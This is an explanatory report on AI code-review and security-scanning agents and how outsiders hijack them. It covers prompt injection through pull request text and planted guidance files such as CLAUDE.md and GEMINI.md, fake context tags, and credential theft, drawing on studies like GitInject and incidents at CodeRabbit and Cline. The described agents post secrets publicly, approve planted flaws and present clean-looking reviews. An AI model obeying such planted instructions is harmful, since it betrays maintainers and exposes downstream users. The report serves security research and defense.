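# Can an AI model that audits code become a threat to other people's software?

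## What does an AI code auditor read, run and hold?

An AI code auditor is an AI model, with its tools, that reviews code changes, scans code for flaws, or tests whether an attacker could exploit them. Traditional code scanners, which are much older than language models, compare code with a list of known bad patterns. An AI code auditor works more like a hired security researcher. OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* describes a product of the same name that reads code, runs tests and explores realistic attack paths. The model in such a product is an agent, which means it works in many steps and acts through tools such as a command line or a browser. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's instructions, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions.

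The auditor also holds credentials, which are tokens, keys or passwords that let their holder act on a system. It needs at least one to fetch private code or post a comment. The same program therefore reads text that strangers wrote, may run their code, and holds somebody else's credentials.

A project keeps its code and the history of every change in a repository, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab. A pull request is a proposed change to that code. Outsiders can usually submit one, and the project's maintainers merge or reject it. A build pipeline (CI/CD) is the automated process that tests, builds and publishes the software. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of GitHub's own pipeline system, GitHub Actions. Maintainers write a workflow file, and an event such as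 a new pull request starts the workflow, which consists of one or more jobs. Each job runs as a series of steps on a machine called a runner, and each step either runs a command or calls a reusable component called an "action".

Many pipelines finish by uploading the program to a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Other projects download it from there as a dependency, an outside package that their own software needs to work. Dependencies have dependencies of their own. A program's software supply chain is all the code, tools, packages and services used to build and deliver it.

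### Three kinds of auditor

The reviewer examines pull requests. GitHub sells one as Copilot code review, which has used tools to search the wider repository since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). A Copilot review usually takes under 30 seconds. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a managed service in which several agents examine the change in parallel on Anthropic's machines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a third product, which posts only the most serious issues and can push a fix to the branch if someone asks and it has permission.

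The scanner reads a whole repository, including code that nobody has touched for years. With the product in Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a customer connects up to eight repositories to a project. The model writes a threat model (a description of who might attack the software and where), runs a deep first scan, and scans again as new changes land. People decide which fixes to apply. The code-review company CodeRabbit sells both kinds of auditor, and its *Security Agent* makes the same distinction between them, with the scanner searching the committed codebase beyond the current pull request.

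The tester tries to confirm a flaw by exploiting it. Codex Security does this after scanning. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* for the product, it copies the repository into a temporary container, may try to build the project there, and runs commands to reproduce the suspected flaw. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has an agent that goes further and tests running applications. Customers give it target web addresses, login details and source code, and AWS says the agent then "executes sophisticated attack chains" against the target. It also builds its own tools to carry out the exploits.

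A single product can do more than one of these jobs. AWS Security Agent does all three, and Codex Security does two. It matters which job is running at a given moment, because a customer who buys a scanner may also have switched on a program that executes code.

### One review, from pull request to comment

Suppose the maintainers of a public project want Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for GitHub Actions, to review every pull request. An outsider forks the repository (copies it to their own account), edits some files and opens a pull request. GitHub then looks for a workflow triggered by that event.

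The default settings often prevent an automatic review of a stranger's pull request. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* describes a check that fails the run unless the person who triggered it has write access to the repository. On public repositories, GitHub also withholds stored secrets from runs triggered by a fork's pull request, so the action has no key for calling the model. Maintainers who want strangers' work reviewed automatically have to loosen these restrictions. They can exempt listed users from the write-access check, or choose a different trigger that gives the job access to secrets. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) note in *GitInject* that Google documents that trigger for its Gemini action alongside a security warning. In their own tests on GitHub, they switched only the Gemini workflow to it.

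Once the maintainers let the workflow run on an outsider's pull request, GitHub assigns a runner, and the first step fetches the code. This is normally the project as it would look with the pull request merged, so the outsider's files are now on the runner's disk. The same step also leaves the job's GitHub token on that disk for later steps to use, unless the workflow turns that option off. Google's example workflow turns it off, but the example workflows for Claude and Codex that Isbarov and colleagues tested did not.

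Next the harness assembles the instructions. It starts with the maintainers' prompt and adds the material for review, typically the pull request's title, description and changed lines. It also looks for files of standing project guidance, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Anthropic's managed reviewer puts one such file, REVIEW.md, in every agent's instructions at the highest priority. GitHub Copilot reads guidance files from the branch under review so that developers can try out new guidance before merging it, which means that the person proposing a change can also propose instructions for its reviewer.

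The model then works in a loop. It requests a tool, for example to show a file. The harness checks the request against the list of tools the maintainers allowed, runs it, and adds the result to the model's input. The model makes further requests until it has enough information for a verdict. The allowed list varies a lot. With a plain-text prompt, Claude Code Action gives the model no shell and no access to GitHub's interface until the maintainers grant them. Anthropic's example review workflow allows viewing the pull request and commenting on it. Google's allows a handful of commands that read and search files. The example workflow from Cline, another maker of coding agents, set no restriction, though it answers comments on issues (bug reports and requests), a task related to code review.

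Finally, the result goes back to GitHub, usually as comments on particular lines. The model can post these itself through a tool. In OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, the model only returns structured text, and an ordinary script turns it into comments. The power to approve a pull request is separate from the power to comment on it. Anthropic's managed reviewer never approves or blocks a pull request. Copilot by default leaves a comment that does not count towards required approvals, but administrators can configure it to approve.

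While it runs, the job holds a key for the model provider and a GitHub token. If somebody else uses the key, its owner is charged. The token can allow more access than the task needs. Anthropic's GitHub app serves every Claude feature that connects to GitHub, and GitHub requires the installer to accept all of an app's permissions. A team that wants comments on pull requests therefore also gives the app write access to the repository's files. Teams using Claude Code Action can instead set up a custom app with fewer permissions, but Anthropic's managed reviewer requires the official app.

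### What each kind can touch

The table gives the usual case. Settings can widen or narrow every cell.

| | Reviewer | Scanner | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | The proposed change, its description, surrounding code, project guidance files | Whole repositories, their history, design documents | Source code, documentation, responses from the running program |
| Runs | Search and viewing tools; sometimes a shell | Analysis tools; project code only if it also validates findings | The project's code, plus attack tools that the model writes |
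| Reaches over the network | The code host and the model provider; on a self-managed runner, whatever else its network rules allow | The code host and the model provider; possibly a package registry, if it builds the project | The target's addresses and any service the target calls |
| Can change | Comments; approvals or code, if permitted | Its own findings; code through patches that people accept | Data and state in the target; code through proposed fixes |
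| Holds | A repository token and a model key | Access to several repositories at once | Login details for the target, often repository access too |

Auditors further to the right in the table run more code and touch more live systems. But the reviewer is the most exposed to strangers, since anyone who can open a pull request can put text in front of it. The scanner's text comes mostly from people whose changes the project trusted enough to merge, and from whoever wrote any outside code the project has copied in.

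### Who else is exposed

A third party, for these purposes, is anyone whose software or systems the auditor can affect, other than the party that runs it.

An AI code auditor most directly affects the people who wrote the code it audits. Contributors to a project have their work checked by a tool they did not choose. So do developers whose open-source packages a company has copied into its own repository, and they may not know that a scan took place. Anthropic's terms for Claude Security forbid customers to scan other people's code, including open source, unless it is part of the customer's own codebase. For its separate scanning plugin, Anthropic tells users to scan only code that they own or have permission to test. These rules apply to the customer and place no technical limit on the program.

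Users of the published software are further removed from the auditor and far more numerous. If someone uses the auditor's access to change a release, the package registry delivers that change to everyone who updates. Isbarov and colleagues make this point about open-source projects, where one compromised repository can affect every downstream user. Those users cannot see that an auditor was involved.

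Another group is the operators of services the auditor can reach. Testers raise the hardest case, because the owner of a web shop can agree to an attack on the shop but not on the payment processor and login provider that the shop probably calls.

We know only roughly how many projects run such tools. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub's public code and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI action. These counts are too high for code review alone, because they include workflows that sort bug reports or write code on request. They also leave out private repositories and managed services like Copilot's, which don't need a workflow file. Using a different collection method, Wang and colleagues found 13,392 workflows across 10,792 repositories.

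Neither count measures how many of these workflows a stranger can start, but Wang and colleagues report a related figure. Of the 1,033 actions they examined from GitHub's AI-assisted category and from keyword searches, only 21 offered an explicit control over who may trigger them. Nearly a third of the 1,033 did not use a language model, so the share among those that did is somewhat higher than 2%, but still small.

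### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the compiler to open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

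The compiler used its own right to write to the billing file on behalf of a user who had no right to touch it. Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found problems with all of them. The compiler could refuse to write in that directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep updating the list. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the licence. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from each and no way to keep the two authorities separate.

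His remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would supply a capability for the output file, the company would supply another for the statistics, and each write would have to use the matching capability. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply.

An AI reviewer is in the same position as the compiler. The maintainers give it a token, and an outsider supplies the text it reads. If that text contains instructions and the model follows them as if they came from its operator (prompt injection), GitHub accepts the valid token and carries out the request. Hardy's compiler kept track of which file was for statistics and which was for the user, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system. A language model has no dependable record of whose instructions it is following, so better-designed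 permissions can limit what it can do (least privilege) but can't stop it from confusing an outsider's instructions with its operator's.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that everything a model reads, from its operator's instructions to a stranger's web page, ends up in one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source. He warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the content, and the agent may fetch the private data and send it out.

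Willison's closest example to a code audit is a tool server that connects models to GitHub. It alone supplied all three parts because it could read public issues, which anyone may write, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed the private material.

A reviewer on a public repository fails the test even though the code is already public, because the runner holds a token and a model key, which are private data. The pull request is the untrusted content. A comment on a public page is enough for outside communication, since the attacker can read it there. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, may block all other outbound traffic and still leave this route open, because posting comments is the reviewer's job. A scanner that reports only to a private dashboard is safer, provided it has no other way to send data out, whereas a tester has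 network access by design.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, but an auditor can also do damage without leaking anything. If an outsider persuades it to pass a flawed change, the flaw goes out to the project's users. Similarly, in Hardy's case, Tymshare lost its billing file even though the user learned nothing from it.

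## Can the code under review give the auditor orders?

It can, in many of the setups researchers have tested. Text written by outsiders has led AI reviewers to post credentials in public comments and to approve code with a planted flaw. How often this works depends on the model, where the text enters, and how the harness presents it.

### Why the model can't just ignore orders in the code

A model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, so providers have tried to add structure with roles. The harness splits the input into messages and labels each with a role, and the provider trains the model to follow the message with the more trusted role when two conflict. OpenAI has five roles, which from most to least trusted are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. If the model opens a file with a tool and an order hidden in that file conflicts with the maintainers' prompt, the model should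 therefore follow the prompt.

Only training enforces this ranking, so whether a model follows it in a given case depends on how well its training covers that case. A model has no check like the one in an operating system, which blocks a user who lacks permission from opening a file, however the user words the request.

Auditing makes the problem harder because the auditor has to take comments and notes in the code into account. A developer may leave a comment that another function has already checked the input, and a good reviewer uses that information. A note that a different team reviews a certain folder may also be true. But an attacker can write the same sentences, and the auditor can't tell from the wording which ones are honest.

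The harness can make the problem worse by giving an outsider's text a high-authority role. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied how 12 harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, assemble the model's input. They planted random markers in the files, settings and other sources that each harness might draw on, then looked for the markers in the requests it sent to the model. They confirmed that 282 sources reached the model, 183 of them (65%) in the system role. Outsiders can write to some of these. For example, when Claude Code starts in a repository, it copies the five latest commit messages into its system-level input. A commit message is a note attached to a saved change, written by whoever made the change.

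Nearly all the harnesses also use tags, like those in a web page, to mark where each piece of input begins and ends. The tags are plain text, so an outsider can write a fake closing tag, and the model may mistake the words after it for the harness's own.

Li and colleagues call the general problem context privilege escalation. Text can move from a source with a low role into one with a higher role. It can also move from a source that lasts for one session into one that the harness will load again later, for the whole project or for every project on the machine. For instance, an order in a web page might lead an agent to copy it into a memory file, which the harness then loads at every start.

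### Two routes: the request text and the project file

The simpler route is for an outsider to write an order into the title or description of a pull request. The harness then pastes that text into the prompt as material for review.

The other route is configuration-file injection, which is prompt injection through a project file that the harness loads as trusted instructions. The review job normally fetches the project with the pull request already merged in. If a stranger's pull request adds or changes a guidance file such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, the harness loads that version before the review begins and before any maintainer has accepted it.

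Isbarov and colleagues found this behaviour in the tools of all three large providers. Gemini CLI loads the file as trusted project memory, Codex searches the folders for it, and Anthropic's action instructs the model to "always read and follow" it. Li and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code put such files in the user role, while Cline and several others put them in the system role, so the role label can't fully explain the file's authority. The way the harness introduces the file probably matters too.

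A maintainer may not notice the file either. Gemini CLI searches the project's subfolders, so the file can sit deep inside what looks like a folder of build output.

Configuration-file injection also weakens a standard security precaution for public projects on GitHub, which is to start jobs with the ordinary pull-request trigger so that a stranger's code doesn't run with the project's privileges. An AI reviewer is a privileged program, and a stranger can steer it with written instructions without getting any code to run.

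### What GitInject found

Isbarov and colleagues built a framework called GitInject to test both routes on live pipelines. For each run, it creates a new public repository, installs a real workflow, submits a pull request or issue that carries the attack, and waits for GitHub's runner to finish. It then checks the outcome and deletes the repository. If an attack leaves a trace, such as a token in a comment, the framework checks GitHub's records, so a hijacked model cannot mislead it with false claims.

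The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios, with five runs each, on five workflows from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline). Three of the workflows audit code by reviewing pull requests, and the other two handle issues. Each provider was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high severity.

The scenarios paired attacks with workflows in 23 combinations, and 15 of them succeeded against at least one model. Stealing credentials worked in 5 of 10 combinations, and misleading the reviewer worked in 5 of 6. Listing an owner's private repositories worked in 1 of 3, against Cline's issue assistant running an old model. Running up the owner's model bill worked in all 4.

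The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded against each model, leaving out the billing attack.

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
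| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every order given through the text, but seven followed both orders given through the file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted orders from both sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest tested from Google, resisted the orders in the text but followed those in the file.

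The billing attack, which uses a very long pull request description to keep the model busy, still worked on Opus 4.7. It costs the owner $1.11 per pull request, compared with $0.32 when the model refuses. The description gives the model a lot of work but contains no outside order for it to recognise.

These figures describe fully automated review, in which no maintainer approves the run first. They therefore apply to projects that have loosened GitHub's default restrictions so that the reviewer can run on outsiders' contributions.

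#### The paired control

The clearest evidence that an order's placement affects whether it succeeds comes from Google's workflow. Gemini CLI hides its model key from the commands that the model runs, but it keeps the key in its own process, which those commands had permission to read. Isbarov and colleagues tested an order to fetch the key on the three Gemini models, with five runs per model for each placement. The order failed in every run when it was in the pull request description and succeeded in every run when it was in GEMINI.md.

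Fourteen such comparisons were possible, two attacks for each of the seven models that followed a file. In ten of them, the file worked and the text failed. Both worked in the other four, which involved GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models.

Every result on GitHub was either 0 of 5 or 5 of 5, which is unusually consistent for language models. The results may have depended on the attacks' particular wording, so the researchers had another model write ten paraphrases of two attacks for each route and ran each paraphrase once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the file versions still worked and all the text versions still failed.

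#### Other platforms

Two of the Claude attacks, one that stole a token and one that misled the reviewer, also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face. Both succeeded in 5 of 5 runs on each platform when delivered through the file. When delivered through the text, both failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft succeeded in 5 of 5 runs and the attack that misled the reviewer succeeded in 1 of 5.

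Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives request text the same authority as the configuration file, but they did not inspect the agent to confirm this. They wrote the GitLab workflow themselves, so the result is not evidence about GitLab's own AI product.

#### Why simulators missed the attacks

Researchers usually test agents in simulators, where a program intercepts the model's tool calls and returns made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 pipeline attacks through three simulators and compared the verdicts with live runs. Fourteen of the attacks succeeded live. AgentDojo missed 10 of those 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them.

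The simulators were usually missing the runner. A real runner may have a GitHub token on its disk, but a hijacked model that looks for the token in a simulator finds nothing, and the simulator records a failed attack. InjecAgent and ToolEmu still agreed with the live results 80% of the time, because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did. Neither was designed for pipelines, and a maintainer who relied on their scores would learn very little about a reviewer's safety.

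Live runs can also show that outsiders can't exploit a workflow that looks vulnerable. One attack targeted an agent that repairs failing tests, which is similar to an auditor with permission to change code. In all five runs from the owner's account, text in a test's error message led the agent to move a release label onto unreviewed code. When the researchers tried the attack from an outsider's fork, GitHub never started the job.

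### A reviewer that overlooks a planted flaw

An attacker may not need a credential. In one GitInject scenario, the pull request adds a module that protects a website against forged requests by comparing a secret token with the expected value. The planted comparison takes slightly longer when more of the token is right, so someone who times the replies can work out the token. A comment beside it falsely describes it as constant-time.

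The pull request also adds a guidance file with a section on the reviewer's scope. According to the file, a separate security team reviews comparisons in such modules, so the reviewer should not flag them. Claude then called the token comparison appropriate and raised only issues unrelated to security. Without the file, Claude flagged the flaw. A Gemini model scored these runs because a missing warning leaves no trace that a script could check. The researchers read every verdict.

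When placed in a file, the attack worked against the same seven models as the token theft. When placed in the request text and disguised as an internal audit notice, it worked only against GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models. Removing the reviewer's tools doesn't stop this attack, because it needs none, and the log shows an ordinary review with one fewer finding.

Li and colleagues demonstrated a cruder version with Codex. Their example project is a web server whose guidance file, AGENTS.md, forbids passing data from web requests to the system's command line. An outsider's pull request adds a diagnostics package that does this, which would let anyone who could reach the finished server run commands on it. The pull request also adds a second guidance file, which excludes the diagnostics package from review and has a name that Codex treats as an override. Codex loaded this file instead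 of the owners' file, so its instructions no longer included the rule against the flaw.

Codex found no vulnerability and approved the change, and the project's workflow merged it. When the researchers submitted the same code without the override file, Codex reported the flaw and asked for changes. They don't say how many times they ran the test, so the case shows that the attack can work but not how often. The attack also depends on the project letting the reviewer's approval trigger a merge, which is not the default with the main commercial reviewers. In a more cautious project, a person would still have to read the change, but they would also see an AI review that reported no problems.

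### Attacks on the vendors' own products

GitInject's repositories existed only for the tests. Other researchers have gone after products and repositories that people actually use.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack called "Comment and Control". Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and confirmed the attack against three products, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The first, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, is an AI code auditor in the full sense. The second was Google's Gemini CLI Action, where the researchers attacked a workflow that handles issues. The third, GitHub's Copilot Agent, takes on issues and writes code to resolve them.

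An attacker writes an order into a pull request title, an issue or a comment, and the agent posts the stolen key or token on GitHub. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* points out that the attacker needs no outside server to collect it.

A copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster gives details of two of the cases. In one, Gemini publicly posted its own model key. According to a news report also copied on ThreatCluster, the attack placed a fake section of "trusted" content after the real additional content, which is another example of the plain-text boundary problem. In the other, GitHub filtered the agent's environment, scanned for secrets and ran a network firewall, all outside the model, but Guan got past all three protections.

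Google paid Guan and the other finders a $1,337 bounty. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that all three vendors paid bounties but none published a security advisory or a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). If that is right, projects running an affected version got no warning through the usual channels.

In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* had already reported the same pattern in workflows at five or more Fortune 500 companies and in Google's Gemini CLI repository. Google patched the repository within four days.

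At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on the vendors' own repositories. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the repositories ran the vendors' default configurations and that an attacker needed to open only one issue. Accounts of the damage differ. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole pipeline secrets from the repositories. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* gives a narrower account for OpenAI, in which one agent's run could leave behind a file of instructions that a second agent then followed.

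Google's flaw got the maximum severity score of 10. The agent's commands could read credentials from the harness's own process, the same permission that GitInject exploited. SC Media reports that the vendors have issued fixes and that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

Novee got in through an issue, and the OpenAI workflow looked for duplicate bug reports, so these cases are not strictly code review, but the same harnesses also run code reviewers. The February 2026 compromise of Cline's releases, described in the next section, also began with an issue.

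### How many projects are exposed

Wang and colleagues provide the best available count. Their tool, TaintAWI, reads workflow files and traces outsiders' text from an issue or pull request into a model's prompt, and from there to whatever the workflow does with the model's answer. Among 13,392 workflows, it found 881 with such a path. In 362 of these, a check on who could start the job blocked outsiders. The tool reported the other 519, and the researchers read these and confirmed that 496 were exploitable, which is 3.7% of all the workflows. The community had not known about 343 of them.

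Issue text was a source in 86.5% of the confirmed cases and pull request text in only 10.1%, or 50 cases, so the 3.7% is not the share of AI code auditors that a stranger can hijack. In 79% of the confirmed cases, the workflow used GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which calls a model without giving it any tools. The harm in those cases comes from a later script that uses the model's answer without checking it.

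The consequences also vary a lot. OpenAI's Codex repository had a workflow that any user could start. It pasted each new issue into a prompt, and a script applied the labels that the model chose. An outsider who controlled the model's answer could at least mislabel bug reports, which is a nuisance. In other workflows, the model's answer goes into a shell command or changes the project's files.

The researchers also didn't attack the 496 workflows, and a missing secret or an unusual repository setting could stop an attack that looks possible on paper. TaintAWI also misses some real cases. The researchers found 13 genuine ones among 400 alerts that other scanners raised and TaintAWI did not. More importantly for code review, TaintAWI follows text fields such as titles and descriptions but not guidance files inside a pull request, so the 3.7% excludes the route that worked best in GitInject.

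A comparison between products is more useful. Dividing the confirmed cases by the number of workflows that use each action gives very different rates.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Google Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| OpenAI Codex | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

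Wang and colleagues found that 21 actions, including the Claude and Codex actions, let a project control who may start them. The other two actions in the table do not. People also use the four actions for different work, so the check can't explain all of the difference, but a difference this large suggests that the default matters a great deal. Few projects add their own protection; of the 881 workflows with a path for outsiders' text, only 56 had an effective check in the workflow file itself.

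Wang and colleagues formally reported 85 of the new cases. They had received 26 replies when they wrote, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24.

### Will newer models solve it?

Providers keep training their models against prompt injection, and GitInject shows that this work has had some effect. Older Claude and GPT models followed the instructions in the planted file every time, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never did. If the trend continued, configuration-file injection might affect only older models.

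But the evidence that the two models are resistant is thin. Each faced two file attacks, with five runs of each attack. When an attack never succeeds in *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for an unknown success rate) is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). For five runs that is 43%, so an attack that failed all five times could still work two times in five on average. Bringing the upper end down to 1% would take about 380 failures in a row.

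This calculation is probably too pessimistic about the exact attacks in the test. GitInject's GitHub results cover more than fifty combinations of attack, workflow and model, and every one scored either 0 or 5. If success rates near 40% were common, some would have scored in between. It seems more likely that a given wording nearly always works on a given model or nearly always fails. But a real attacker can try another wording. Claude models refused every order in GitInject's request text, but Guan's Comment and Control succeeded against Anthropic's security reviewer through text of the same general kind.

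*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

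Attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 2.51%, the lowest of the three settings. Some of these tasks were close to a code audit, since they imitated pull request reviews, with the attack in a description, a code comment or a configuration file. The participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a stranger on GitHub may lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange.

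Even a 0.5% success rate is not very reassuring if an attacker can try many times. At a constant rate, an attacker would have even odds of success after about 140 tries. The rate varied across tasks, and nobody found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios. But attacks on every model kept succeeding at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Public projects also publish their workflow files, so an attacker can copy one into a private repository, test attacks there with their own model key, and target the real project only when an attack works. GitInject used much the same method for research.

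The competition gives some reason for optimism. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But robustness was more closely related to a model's family and training than to its general ability, and its correlation with scores on a test of scientific knowledge was weak and not statistically significant. Attacks that worked on strong models also often worked on others. Those that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. The models in the competition are older than the newest in GitInject, and providers have released newer models since both.

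Some failures would remain even with a model that never obeyed an injection. Li and colleagues describe a maintainer who asks Cline to check an issue, warns it about prompt injection, and tells it to print any suspicious text instead of obeying it. The model spots the injection and prints it. But Cline's harness reads tool requests from the model's text, and the printed attack contains text formatted as a tool request. The harness treats it as a request from the model and writes the attacker's files. The attack worked with GPT-5.5, which is newer than either of the GitInject models that resisted.

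Li and colleagues also measured how far planted orders travel in the 12 harnesses. They identified 1,761 possible paths from a less trusted source to a more trusted or longer-lasting one. With GPT-5.5, the order arrived and changed the agent's behaviour on 1,034 of them, compared with 1,028 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The test orders were harmless, such as adding a greeting to the answer, so the models had little reason to refuse. These results measure how readily a harness passes text along such paths, and the models might well have resisted malicious orders more.

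Training a model to distrust guidance files could also make it a much less useful reviewer, because it might disregard the project's real conventions. Isbarov and colleagues argue that the file's authority is what makes it useful. Either the project's owner or an attacker could have written a file that lists folders to skip. The harness is better placed than the model to distinguish the two cases, because it can check whether the file comes from the project's main branch or from the pull request.

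## How does a hijacked auditor reach software it was never asked to review?

A hijacked auditor reaches other software mostly through credentials. Anyone who controls an auditor can usually read what the auditor's job can read, and a stolen token often works from any machine. If the token can write to a repository or publish a package, the thief can change software the auditor never reviewed. Update systems then deliver the change to users, many of whom install the newest version automatically.

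The damage therefore depends heavily on what the owner lets the auditor access. A hijacked auditor on a hobby project can endanger thousands of companies if the machine it runs on also holds the publishing token for a popular library. If the auditor has only a token for posting comments, it can mislead the maintainers but can't publish anything.

### CodeRabbit: one key for every customer

In January 2025, researchers from the security company Kudelski Security ran their own code on a production server of CodeRabbit, an AI code auditor, without having to fool the model. Amiet (2025), in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, explains that the service also runs dozens of conventional analysis tools on pull requests. One of them, RuboCop, checks Ruby programs and takes its settings from a file in the project, which can name extra code for it to load. CodeRabbit used the settings file from the pull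 request, so whoever wrote the pull request could choose code for CodeRabbit's server to run.

The researchers submitted theirs from a new private repository on a free trial account. They needed no access to anyone else's project.

CodeRabbit normally confined such tools to a sandbox, but RuboCop ran outside it, in an environment that held the service's secrets. The researchers obtained keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, a database password, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. The app key was the most dangerous for other people's software because its holder can act as CodeRabbit on GitHub and request an access token for any account that has installed the app. Each token soon expires, but the holder can request new ones until CodeRabbit replaces the key.

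Customers had installed the app more than 80,000 times and given it permission to change their code. CodeRabbit's website listed 1 million repositories under review, and Amiet says the key gave write access to all of them. But the demonstration covers only GitHub, and the number there was probably lower, since Amiet also says the million likely includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms.

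With that access, an attacker could have copied private code, changed it, or replaced the files that a project offers for download. The app lacked permission to edit workflow files, so an attacker could not have used the most direct route to the secrets in customers' own pipelines. The researchers only queried a couple of installations to confirm that the key worked, listed CodeRabbit's own private repositories, and reported the flaw.

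While the server was running the researchers' code, CodeRabbit's model reviewed the same pull request and posted a warning about a critical security risk. The warning was correct but had no effect, because the harness ran RuboCop regardless of the model's review. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented this.

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) accepts the finding and calls the misplaced tool an "oversight on our part". According to the company, it disabled RuboCop within one hour, replaced the exposed credentials within three, and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. An audit found no other service outside the sandbox, and CodeRabbit added automatic checks to keep it that way. The company's investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, but its summary states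 that none was accessed, which is harder to prove.

Kudelski Security published the details in August 2025. Amiet adds that other vendors the researchers contacted never replied and that their products were still vulnerable.

### Cline: a bug-report bot next to the release job

Cline's coding agent is available as an editor extension and as a command-line program. In December 2025 the company added a bot that sorted incoming bug reports. The bot ran on Claude Code Action, which other projects use to review pull requests, though Cline's bot did not audit code.

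Anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the model's prompt, and the model could run shell commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes tests on a copy of the repository in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed an instruction in the title on every attempt. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, so a low average attack success rate was little protection against an instruction written for this workflow.

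The bot's GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code, and the bot's only other secret was its model key. A hijacker could still reach the release process through a cache, a store of files that jobs keep so that later runs don't have to download them again. Jobs that run on a GitHub project's main branch share a cache, and any of them can write to it, even if its workflow file never mentions caching. Cline's nightly release job loaded outside code from this cache and ran it with access to the publishing tokens, so a job with far fewer permissions could replace the code that the release job ran.

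The tokens for nightly builds could also publish finished releases. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension tie each token to a publisher rather than a single product, and on npm Cline used the same package for nightly and finished versions. The extension had about 5 million installs, so a thief with these tokens could have caused a far larger incident than the one that followed.

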